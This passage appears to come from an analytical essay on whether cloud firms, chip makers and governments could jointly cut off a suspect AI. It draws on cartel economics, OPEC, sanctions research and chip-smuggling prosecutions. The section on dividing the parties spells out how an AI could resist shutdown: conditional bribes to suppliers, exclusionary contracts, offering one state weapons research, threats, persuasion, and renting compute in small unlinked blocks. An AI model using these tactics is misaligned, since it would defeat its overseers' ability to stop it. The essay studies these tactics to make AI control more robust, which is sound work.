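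The small-coalition result does not apply when a cut-off needs every supplier in a layer, because any firm that left would end the cut-off. A firm that values the cut-off more than what it would lose by refusing would therefore not gain by leaving. If 46 of 50 firms must refuse, the stable coalition has 46 members, though the firms would still have to decide which four could keep their customer.

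### What ends real cartels

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average. Many broke up in less than a year, while others lasted five to ten years or longer. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement ended more.

Levenstein and Suslow (*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Nearly 80% ended when competition authorities intervened, in some cases because a member had confessed in return for leniency. Cheating was the main cause in only six cases. Others ended because the cartel lost control of the market to outside producers. Chinese producers of vitamin B6, for example, raised their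 share of the world market from 3% to 48% between 1991 and 1993, and the cartel gave up in 1994.

The number of members, which matters so much in the theory, had no measurable effect on how long these cartels lasted. That may be because most operated in industries with only a few large firms, and many cartels with a lot of members relied on a trade association to organize them. However, a cartel was more likely to collapse if one of its members earned too little to pay the interest on its debts, since such a firm cannot wait for future profits. A coalition against a suspect AI should therefore worry about cloud firms that have borrowed heavily to build data centers.

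Cartels that punished cheats were more likely to collapse, while those that had agreed in advance how to compensate one another were less likely to. In the vitamin A cartel, a firm that had sold more than its share at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the firms that had sold less. Levenstein and Suslow think such schemes help partly by reducing the incentive to cheat, but members who already trust one another may also find a scheme easier to set up. Suppliers could similarly share the revenue they lose by refusing service, so that the firm hosting most of the AI does not bear most of the loss.

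These figures may overstate how long an agreement to withhold usually lasts, because cartels that collapse quickly often escape prosecution and so never enter the data. But governments were trying to break up most of these cartels, and government action is the most common cause of a cartel's end. Suppliers would not face that threat if competition law allowed them to refuse together.

### OPEC's quotas

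Levenstein and Suslow left out legal cartels such as OPEC, a group of oil-exporting countries. OPEC sets a quota for each member's production, and in recent years it has coordinated with Russia, Kazakhstan and others as OPEC+. The eight countries that had promised extra cuts exceeded their combined target by only 0.6% in February 2026, according to TASS's *Eight OPEC+ states’ output 189,000 bpd above target in February* (2026). Kazakhstan produced 522,000 barrels a day more than its quota, but Russia was 390,000 below its own.

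OPEC+ also has a form of compensation, in which a country that has produced too much promises to make up for it by producing less later. Rigzone's *OPEC Receives Updated Compensation Plans from 4 Countries* (2026) puts Kazakhstan's ordinary quota for February at 1.569 million barrels a day and the cut it owed for past excess at 569,000, which made its target about 1 million. It produced about 1.52 million, so it kept within its ordinary quota but made almost none of the compensating cut.

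War in the Gulf then cut several members' production far below their quotas, so later totals are poor evidence of whether members comply. But Kazakhstan, whose output the war did not limit, exceeded its target by 1.162 million barrels a day in May, according to TASS's *OPEC+ 'seven' oil output falls 7.646 mln bpd below target in May* (2026). The members nevertheless extended the deadline for making up past overproduction to the end of December.

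The United Arab Emirates, OPEC's third-largest producer, left on May 1 after more than fifty years as a member. It could produce 4.85 million barrels a day, nearly 40% more than six years earlier, according to The National (2026). The New Arab's *Why did the UAE leave OPEC?* gives its quota as 3.4 million. Once the war no longer limited its exports, the UAE would earn more revenue by producing at full capacity than by keeping to the quota, unless the oil price fell by more than 30%. The cost of producing the extra oil would reduce the gain somewhat.

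An analyst at the research firm Rystad told JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, that once oil demand is declining, producers with spare capacity may prefer to sell now. Cartel theory predicts this, because the less a market will be worth later, the less a firm loses when the cartel ends. Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026) reports that the remaining seven countries still agreed on their targets for that month.

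OPEC+ can survive a lot of cheating because the oil price depends on total production. In February, Russia's shortfall made up for most of Kazakhstan's excess. But a cloud firm that refuses to host a suspect AI cannot make up for another that does.

### When there is only one round

Suppliers might get only one chance to refuse. If the first defection lets the AI copy itself somewhere out of reach, later punishment cannot undo the damage, though the fear of it might still deter a supplier. Repeated dealing does more to hold a refusal together if a short lapse does little harm. Suppose ten patient firms expect a refusal to last a week. If they check on each other once a day, they expect seven rounds, which is too few to sustain a price cartel of ten. If they check hourly, they expect 168, which is plenty.

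Firms can also punish a defector in their other dealings. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that are alone in one market and share a second market with a third firm. Collusion in the second market would normally require a discount factor of 0.67, but 0.60 is enough because the two firms can punish each other in both markets. Cloud firms also do business with one another outside any refusal, so Microsoft, for example, could threaten to stop renting servers from a smaller cloud firm that hosted the AI. Firms could still punish a defector this way even if the suspect AI never came back.

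### Avoided harm instead of profit

Cartel members divide a profit, so each gets less as the cartel grows, but suppliers that stop a dangerous AI all avoid the same harm, however many they are. Suppose the AI's business brings in 40 per period, split equally when all the firms serve it, and stopping the AI is worth 30 to each firm. If one firm defects, it gets all the AI's business for that period, and nobody avoids the harm. From the next period on, every firm serves the AI again. The table compares the discount factor this refusal needs with the one a price cartel needs.

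| Number of firms | Price cartel | Refusal to serve the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.28 |

The refusal becomes easier to sustain with more firms because each gives up a smaller part of the AI's business. In the example, each firm loses 20 to gain 30 when there are two firms, but loses only 4 for the same gain when there are ten. So the rule that larger cartels need more patience does not apply here. But the example assumes that every firm values the cut-off at 30, and larger groups are more likely to include one that doesn't believe in the danger.

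The punishment is also less credible than a price war. To carry it out, the other firms would have to resume serving an AI they considered dangerous. They would probably rather forgive the defector and ask it to stop, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little reason not to defect. In one of his 1994 models, Barrett allows only punishments the parties would not want to renegotiate, and large groups achieve little there too. Canceling a defector's other contracts is more credible because it harms the punishers less.

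Cartel members can also see their profits, while suppliers that stop an AI see only the revenue they lost and may never know whether the AI would have done any harm. Their support for the refusal could therefore weaken even while it is working.

### Hiding sales of computing power

Argus Media lists the growth of shadow fleets of tankers that evade oil sanctions among the reasons it has become harder for producers to manage supply together. Enough computing power for a few copies of an AI would be easier to sell secretly than oil, which is bulky and has to be shipped, because from outside a data center those copies look like any other customer's work. An AI that needed as much computing power as OpenAI does would be much harder to hide.

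Stigler's problem of secret cheating applies at least as much to small sales of computing power as to oil. The AI's activity may show that somebody is supplying it, but not who.

Cartels have shared information to catch members who cheat. Four-fifths of those in Levenstein and Suslow's 2010 study exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Most members of a cardboard cartel sent regular reports on their orders and output to Fides, a Zurich company, which returned only the totals. Totals would not identify the one cloud firm still hosting an AI, so an auditor would need to see each firm's customer records. Even those records might not reveal an AI that rents through a reseller.

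## How an AI could divide the parties trying to cut it off

So far, the rewards for breaking a joint refusal have been ordinary, such as a customer's fees. A suspect AI could also offer suppliers money or useful work, threaten them, or argue that the evidence against it is weak. An AI probably can't sign a contract, but a company or person acting for it can. If the suppliers cannot coordinate, the AI may be able to buy off all of them for less than it would cost to buy off one.

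### Contracts that keep suppliers out of a refusal

Antitrust economists have studied a similar problem, in which a monopolist keeps rivals out by getting its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else. In an example from *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991), there are 100 customers, and a rival needs at least 15 of them to produce efficiently. If the monopolist signs up 86, the rival stays away. A customer who expects the others to sign therefore loses nothing by signing too, and will do it for almost no payment. The example was a reply to skeptics who argued that customers lose more from monopoly prices than the monopolist gains, so it could not afford to compensate them for signing.

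A suspect AI could likewise ask cloud firms to promise not to join any refusal. In the earlier example of fifty equal firms, it could keep running with service from only five. A firm that believes five others have already promised has little reason not to do the same. An ordinary hosting contract with a heavy penalty for suspending service would have much the same effect.

A monopolist can also approach customers one at a time. In another of Rasmusen and colleagues' examples, keeping the rival out is worth 10 per customer to the monopolist and costs each customer 14. The monopolist needs 90 of 100 customers to sign. Paying all 90 would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it stands to gain. But once it has paid 70, it needs only 20 more, which would cost 280 and earn it 300 from the remaining 30. The next ten customers can see that it would go ahead even if they refused, so they sign for nothing,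 and so does everyone after them for the same reason. The first 70 can foresee this, and since none of them can stop it alone, they also sign for nothing. An AI that visibly won over a few suppliers early might therefore win over the rest by offering them little.

Rasmusen and colleagues think exclusion is unlikely if customers can easily talk to each other, so a monopolist has a reason to make sudden offers that expire quickly. Segal and Whinston (2000) showed that a monopolist can do better by paying some customers properly and the rest nothing. In a reply published the same year, Rasmusen and colleagues stress that exclusionary contracts are normally too expensive and work only under limited conditions.

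Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this in an experiment, also titled *Naked Exclusion*, with people playing the buyers and the seller. Communication between the buyers made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make them all the same offer. But when the buyers could communicate, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make unequal offers. Suppliers that talk to each other are therefore better protected against an AI that offers them all the same terms than against one that offers some of them better terms.

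### Paying only for a decisive choice

Suppose five suppliers host an AI, any three can cut it off by refusing service, and a successful cut-off is worth 10 to each supplier. Suppose also, for simplicity, that refusing costs nothing. The AI survives if at least three keep serving it, so it could pay three of them just over 10 each, for a total of just over 30.

Ernesto Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007) describes a much cheaper offer, developed for committees that decide by voting. In this example, the AI promises each supplier slightly more than 10 if that supplier's decision to serve is what saves the AI, and 1 if it makes no difference. The table shows what a supplier gets, depending on what the other four do.

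| Others who serve | Payoff from refusing | Payoff from serving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | slightly more than 10 |
| 3 or 4 | 0 | 1 |

If at most one other supplier serves the AI, the cut-off succeeds anyway, so a supplier gains 1 by serving. If three or four others serve, the cut-off fails anyway, and the supplier again gains 1 by serving. The supplier's choice matters only when exactly two others serve, and then the AI pays it more than it loses from the failed cut-off. Serving is better in every row, so all five serve. Since no single supplier's choice decided the outcome, the AI pays each of them 1, for a total of 5. Each supplier ends up with 1 instead of the 10 it would have had from a cut-off.

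The payment of 1 could be as small as a cent. The large promise matters more, even though the AI never has to keep it. If the AI offered only 1 for serving, three suppliers might still refuse, because each would give up 10 by serving and gain only 1.

The AI doesn't have to approach all five parties, because with four on its side, none of them could change the outcome alone. The table gives the AI's lowest cost depending on how many refusals it needs.

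| Refusals needed for a cut-off | Suppliers the AI must keep | Cost of buying them outright | Cost with Dal Bó's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | just over 50 | just over 50 |
| 2 | 4 | just over 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | just over 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | just over 20 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | just over 10 | 2 |

The offer saves the AI no money when it needs every supplier, because each one is then decisive if the others serve. It costs the AI least when a cutoff requires all five suppliers to refuse, which is the usual situation within a supply layer. The AI then needs only one of them, so it pays two, and neither can cut it off by backing out alone. A company that controls a whole layer is harder to buy off, because the AI could not survive its refusal. This is another reason to build a refusal around choke points.

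Dal Bó suggests his result may help explain why American interest groups get so much for their political spending. An earlier draft cites data in which the benefits average around 10,000 times what the groups spent. This is weak support for his explanation, since a group can get a favor cheaply for many other reasons.

An AI could also save money with simpler offers. *Buying voters* (2024) models a committee of three, in which each member would lose a privately known amount, between 0 and 1, if a proposal passed. The briber pays a fixed sum for a yes vote, whatever the others do. To be certain of buying two members outright, the briber would have to offer close to 2 in total. But if the briber offers all three slightly more than 8/27 each, or about 0.89 in total, the only equilibrium is for all of them to accept. Bribing more members than necessary makes each one less likely to cast the deciding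 vote, so each will accept a smaller bribe. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, a draft paper that uses the same model, applies this to the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who apparently tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others.

### Why the suppliers might not believe the offer

The AI in the example pays at most 5, but the offer works only if suppliers believe it could pay just over 30. If exactly three of them served the AI, it would have needed all three and would owe each slightly more than 10. In a longer draft of *Bribing Voters*, Dal Bó shows that a briber can avoid paying for a majority of a three-member committee if the members believe it could afford one. Freezing most of the AI's money could therefore defeat the offer, even if the AI still had more than enough to make the actual payments.

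Suppliers must also believe that the AI would pay. Dal Bó assumes that the briber will deal with other committees later and so wants to protect its reputation. An AI has a similar reason to keep its word only if it expects to need its suppliers for years. A bank could hold the money in the meantime, but it would be one more party that could refuse. Suppliers might also have to take the AI's word for who had been decisive, because perhaps only the AI would know how little computing power it could run on.

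Threats have a different weakness. If the AI threatens to damage any supplier that refuses to serve it, and the refusal succeeds in cutting it off, it can no longer carry out the threat unless somebody else does so on its behalf. A supplier that refuses while most others keep serving the AI has more to fear, so the suppliers are safer if they all refuse at once than if one goes first.

The AI also needs something to offer a supplier. It could offer money, free engineering work, or a discount on services the supplier already uses. A coalition can probably stop large bank transfers more easily than free work or discounts.

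### Binding the suppliers before the AI makes an offer

The five suppliers could not protect themselves by promising one another to refuse, because Dal Bó's offer makes their choice a prisoner's dilemma. Even a supplier that is sure the other four will refuse gains 1 by serving the AI.

A penalty for serving works better. Suppose the suppliers sign an agreement before the AI approaches them, under which any supplier that keeps serving the AI loses 5. The AI must then compensate a supplier for that penalty whether or not the supplier's choice decides the outcome. Its cheapest plan is to pay four suppliers just over 5 each, so its cost rises from 4 to just over 20. With a penalty of 20, the cost rises to just over 80. Dal Bó points out that committee members who can enforce payments among themselves can raise the price of a bribe as high as they like, but they need a lot of money and reliable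 enforcement.

A public commitment may also help keep a party from defecting. Dal Bó's example is a legislator who votes in public and may lose the next election for a bad vote, even if it didn't change the outcome. Similarly, a cloud firm that had publicly promised to refuse service to an AI that met certain conditions would lose customers' trust if it broke that promise.

Suppliers could instead vote by secret ballot on whether to refuse the AI, then all carry out the result. The AI would notice a refusal because its servers would be gone, but it couldn't see how each supplier had voted. It could therefore pay only for the outcome, and by Dal Bó's reasoning it would have to compensate three of the five in full, at just over 30. The drawback is that nobody could hold a supplier responsible for its vote. Dal Bó concludes that secrecy is the better choice unless members face strong and well-informed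 outside pressure.

The most drastic rule would require every supplier to refuse if any one does. The AI would then have to pay just over 50, as in the top row of the last table. But any one supplier could also shut down the AI by mistake or to hurt a competitor. Dal Bó sees the same problem with giving every committee member a veto. If everyone knows that one of the five suppliers cannot be bought, a rule that two refusals bind the rest is nearly as strong. The AI would have to buy all four of the others, for just over 40.

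### Whether to disclose an approach

Suppliers that warn each other when the AI approaches them could end up helping it. Hoffa apparently wanted each juror to think that the others had already given in, and a supplier that learns of offers to everyone else may likewise conclude that the other suppliers have given in. In an earlier version of Landeo and Spier's paper, secret offers weakened the seller who made them.

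Disclosure is more useful if it reaches someone who can act on it, for example by penalizing those who accept or by making a better offer. Dal Bó notes that a committee's votes can no longer be bought for nothing once a second party bids for them. A government could be that second bidder by compensating suppliers that refuse. But it would have to be ready, because he also finds that if entering the bidding costs even a little, the original briber may never face competition.

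An AI that offers to pay suppliers to keep it running also gives them a reason to think it is acting against human control. If that raised the value of a cut-off from 10 to 20 for each of the five suppliers, the AI would need to look able to pay just over 60 instead of just over 30. Suppliers that are unsure about the AI can therefore gain from reporting its offers, even ones they might have accepted.

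### Favoring one group or one state

Rulers have long used unequal treatment to stay in power. If a ruler falls only when two groups oppose him together, he can take from one and share the proceeds with the other, which then has no reason to join a revolt. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) treats the defense of citizens' rights as a coordination problem of this kind. He argues that the groups have trouble solving it without some central agreement, such as a pact between elites, because their interests differ.

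*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) shows that a ruler may not have to favor anyone to keep groups divided. If one group proposed to remove him, he would tax it heavily and give the money to the group whose help it needed. Both groups foresee this, so neither makes the proposal, and he goes on exploiting both. The strategy works best for rulers with outside income, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, and against groups that think only of the short term.

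An AI could similarly take its business away from the first supplier to call for a refusal and give it to the others. Suppliers might protect themselves by having a neutral body propose the refusal, so that no single firm stands out.

Favoritism could be even more effective between rival states. If copies of the AI run in states X and Y, the AI survives as long as one copy does. It could offer Y better weapons research than it gives X, and Y would then lose both the research and its lead over X by agreeing to a cut-off. If Y's government feared X more than the AI, it might accept the offer even if it knew exactly what the AI was doing. A penalty that private firms agree on among themselves would not deter Y.

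### Doubt, useful work and persuasion

The AI can also persuade suppliers that cutting it off matters less. If it convinces them that the evidence has been misunderstood, it may not have to pay any of them. When a cut-off requires all five suppliers to refuse service, a single supplier who doubts the evidence can prevent it.

The AI may not have to talk to suppliers at all. A hospital that uses it to schedule operations, or a bank that uses it to detect fraud, has its own reasons to ask a government to leave it running. These customers would be sincere, and they might be right about the harm a sudden halt would do. Penalties for accepting bribes don't apply to them. They would have less reason to object if they had a replacement, but it would have to be ready before the dispute began.

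Experiments have shown that conversations with AI models can shift people's views. These results are probably a better guide to how an AI might win over the public or its own customers than to how it might persuade a cloud firm. Participants in the experiments decide alone and risk little, whereas a cloud firm decides through engineers and lawyers who can check the logs and would know that the argument came from the AI under suspicion.

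## How embargoes leak: evidence from sanctions and chip export controls

A suspect AI may still get supplies even if no supplier accepts its money or arguments. Governments have organized joint embargoes for more than a century, and these often leak. Countries outside the coalition may sell the target what members no longer will. Middlemen may buy from members under a false name or destination and pass the goods on. Members may also ignore violations, especially when the target pays far more than other customers. An AI might similarly find a cloud firm in a country that never joined, a reseller with an innocent-sounding name, or a participating firm that asks few questions.

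Embargoes are hard to enforce because scarcity raises the price the target will pay. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that smuggled AI servers can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler pays 100 for a server and loses only the server if caught. At a resale price of 150, smuggling is profitable on average unless the authorities catch more than a third of shipments. At 200, they must catch more than half. Adding a fine of 100 lowers these thresholds to a fifth and a third. But stricter enforcement also makes the servers scarcer, which raises the resale price.

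High prices also tempt governments to let embargoed goods through. A country whose traders earn a large margin on re-exports loses jobs and tax revenue if it polices that trade, while the whole coalition shares the benefit of enforcement.

### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known data on sanctions are in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which draws on 174 case studies. Hufbauer and colleagues score each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target did what the sanctioning countries wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They count a case as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. In an updated count in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Gary Hufbauer finds that 76 of 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014 succeeded, or about a third. Successful episodes lasted 4.4 years on average and failures 8.5. For ambitious goals,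 such as stopping a military campaign, 15 of 53 episodes since 1970 succeeded, which is 28%, although Hufbauer's text gives 22%.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition of Hufbauer and his colleagues' study and accepted only 5. He found that force had settled 18 of the others, that 8 had no evidence the target had made the concession, that 6 were not economic sanctions at all, and that 3 were unclear. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success, because Hufbauer and his colleagues give sanctions credit for helping, while Pape asks whether they can achieve a political goal without force.

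Neither count measures leakage directly. Sanctions are meant to hurt a government until it changes its mind, and it may refuse however much they hurt. Hufbauer describes the 1990 embargo on Iraq as having almost universal participation, yet Iraq left Kuwait only after a war. Pape separates sanctions from a strategic embargo, which withholds particular goods to weaken an enemy's forces. A cut-off is more like a strategic embargo, because an AI without servers stops running even if it hasn't changed its mind. The low success rates of sanctions are therefore weaker evidence against a cut-off than they seem.

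Hufbauer's table contains a clue about suppliers outside the coalition. The joint-action figures below come from subtracting the cases in which the United States acted alone from all its cases.

| Successful US sanctions | 1914–1969 | 1970–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 10 of 19 (53%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
| United States with others | 7 of 17 (41%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

American sanctions without partners became much less successful, while joint ones did about as well as before. One plausible reason is that American goods became easier to replace as other economies grew. The table can't prove this, because governments choose when to act alone, and may do so when nobody else sees a threat.

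### Coalitions that hold and countries that profit

Larger coalitions are not reliably more effective. Hufbauer argues that winning over more countries often means weakening the measures, and that coalitions become less united once members must make sacrifices. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Western allies struggled to agree on sanctions, mainly because the sanctions would hurt Europe much more than the United States.

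International institutions seem to help coalitions hold. Lisa Martin, in *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), found that countries cooperate more when the leading country visibly bears a cost itself and when an international organization has called for the sanctions. An organization also lets members trade favors. For example, when Britain sought European sanctions on Argentina during the 1982 Falklands War, the same governments were bargaining over the European Community's budget and farm prices. Earlier studies had found that sanctions with more cooperation tended to be less successful. Daniel Drezner's evidence, in a 2000 article on multilateral sanctions, pointed to backsliding as the reason. Countries in informal coalitions promised to cooperate and then let trade resume, which happened less when an international organization supported the sanctions. Cloud firms that agree by phone to refuse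 service to a suspect AI would be an informal coalition of this kind.

Bryan Early's *Busted Sanctions* (2015) distinguishes countries that break sanctions by trading with the target for profit from those that give it aid for political reasons. The United Arab Emirates became a trading hub for Iran, while the Soviet Union subsidized Cuba. Early found that America's allies were often among those trading for profit, because they had the commercial links to replace American business and could expect Washington to forgive them. If he is right, the cloud firm most likely to take a suspect AI's business may be in a friendly country with strong commercial links, such as the Emirates, rather than in a hostile one.

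The country leading an embargo can threaten outsiders as well as members. Eric Lorber, replying to Hufbauer in Cato Unbound, describes how the US Treasury made European and Asian companies choose between access to American financial markets and business with Iran, and many left Iran. Chip designers could similarly refuse to supply any cloud firm that hosted the AI, but a firm that already had enough chips could ignore the threat for a while.

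Hufbauer also advises governments to impose sanctions at full strength from the start rather than wait for a larger coalition. That advice is hard to follow for suppliers who need every member of a supply layer to take part. He also warns against canceling existing contracts, because American attempts to do so over a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s caused a backlash from American firms and their European subsidiaries, but a cut-off would mostly involve canceling or suspending existing contracts.

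CoCom, a committee of Western countries and Japan, restricted sales of military technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. It was not based on a treaty, and each member policed its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could mill quieter submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. The sale was worth about $17 million. The export papers described simpler machines that the rules allowed. An employee of a Japanese trading company reported the sale to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the affair became public only in 1987. The US Congress punished both companies, which may have deterred others but could not recover the machines.

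### Western parts in Russian weapons

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to some of the broadest export controls since CoCom. That August, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems recovered in Ukraine contained at least 450 kinds of foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary chips that also go into cars and household appliances, so their makers often didn't know who the final buyer was.

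Direct Western exports to Russia collapsed, and trade moved to other routes. European exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped, particularly of goods that Europe had banned from sale to Russia. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that these exports replaced only a small part of what Russia had lost. For electronics, the larger routes ran through China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield were worth only about 10% less in dollars than before the controls.

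The controls worked like a heavy tax, so dollar figures for Russia's imports understate how far the quantity of goods fell. The Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024, Chinese exporters raised their prices for export-controlled goods by an average of 87% for Russian customers but only 9% for others. If Russia's other suppliers raised prices by similar amounts, spending 10% less would have bought only about half as much.

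Higher chip prices did not keep Russia from building missiles. Chips make up a small part of what a cruise missile costs, so an army will pay double for them, even if less urgent users have to go without. An AI that earns money, or whose operator has plenty, could also pay extra for servers. An 87% markup would raise the weekly rent for a thousand copies of the illustrative model from about $1.5 million to $2.8 million.

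### Estimates of chip smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, forecast that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

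Epoch AI has since estimated that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power and 3% of the world's.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. The first starts from known cases, discounts them for false allegations, and scales up the result on the assumption that investigators have probably found only about a quarter of the diverted chips. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each might handle, which gives 700,000. The two results roughly agree, but the methods share some evidence and the second largely follows CNAS, so the studies don't independently confirm each other. The estimate depends most on the detection rate, which Epoch guessed partly from tax evasion and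 corporate fraud.

The known cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly nine-tenths of that. In one, prosecutors allege a scheme involving servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud firm in Singapore that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and some of the missing chips may never have gone to China. Large schemes may be easier to discover, but if smuggling really is this concentrated, a coalition could stop much of it by watching a few large middlemen.

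CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* argues that people underestimate evasion because smugglers combine several tactics, each of which looks less serious alone. It proposes that Washington certify chip distributors and require the use of approved shipping companies, to make it harder for buyers to redirect chips after they leave port.

### Dummy servers and false labels

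The prosecutions show how middlemen got past the checks. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, according to WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of the firm's servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which says the men broke its rules.

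EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's site in August 2025. Prosecutors say these were dummies and the real servers had already left for China. In December, on the eve of a government inspection, a recording allegedly captured several people using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers between machines. Of the three men charged, one pleaded guilty in November 2026, another has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large.

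Other alleged schemes were simpler. Prosecutors in Houston say workers at a warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". In a Los Angeles case, the shipping papers listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, so the shipment needed no license at the time. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* describes a front company, Janford Realtor, that allegedly paid its American suppliers with money wired from China. According to EconoTimes, the company had never completed a property deal.

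Suppliers had little reason to look for diverted chips. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The indictment dates the $510 million in shipments to that April and May. Huang may well have believed what he said, and an expert told CBS News that smugglers could have evaded an honest effort to track the chips. In December 2026, he acknowledged to Congress that some American AI chips had reached China, according to a lawmaker quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Nvidia says it has complied with the law.

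Enforcement was slow in these cases. The shipments began in 2024, the charges followed in 2026, and in September 2027 the court will sentence the man who pleaded guilty. The threat of prison may discourage other smugglers, but it wouldn't stop an AI that needed servers for only a few weeks.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company could also rent advanced chips in another country instead of importing them. American rules generally allowed this until late 2026, so Epoch left it out of its smuggling estimate. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the committee's chairman citing reports that Chinese developers were remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The buyer's address can also be misleading. *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relays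 a CBS News finding that some US-based companies owned by Chinese firms had leased or sold their chips to others in Southeast Asia.

A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts such rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. Exporters now also need a license to send most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

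"Large" means more than about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That limit makes sense for slowing China's development of new models, which takes thousands of chips, but 750 chips could run 250 copies of the illustrative model. The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked ones, so a customer could apparently rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites and stay below it. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, so a data center has to find out what its customer is running or trust what the customer says.

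The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which gives governments a reason to act against it. Malaysia's trade minister said data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The Thaiger's *Thailand among five countries facing new US AI chip restrictions* reports that China objected to the new rule and hinted at retaliation.

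Rented chips are a less serious leak than smuggled ones for a coalition that may one day want to cut off an AI. The owner of a rented server can close the customer's account within minutes, and an owner in Malaysia may do so if the US and Malaysian governments both insist. Neither government can shut off a chip once it is in a private data center in China. Rules that push Chinese companies from renting to buying could therefore slow China's AI development but make a future cut-off less effective.

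### When the leading country changes its mind

The United States has also relaxed its own embargo. In April 2025, it began requiring licenses for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Three months later, it promised to grant those licenses. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that China had meanwhile agreed to release more rare-earth minerals, which many high-tech products need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip".

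On December 8, 2025, President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second most advanced AI chip, in return for 25% of the revenue. That same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a ring smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

*Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025) explains that the administration thought selling chips to China would discourage Huawei and others from catching up with American designs. Stewart Baker, a former national security official, called it "a delusion" to think this would keep China dependent, since Beijing would build up its own industry regardless. The same disagreement would arise over a suspect AI. A supplier can only cut off a customer that still depends on it, and each refusal gives the customer a reason to find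 another supplier. But the customer's dependence gives the supplier no leverage if the supplier is never willing to refuse.

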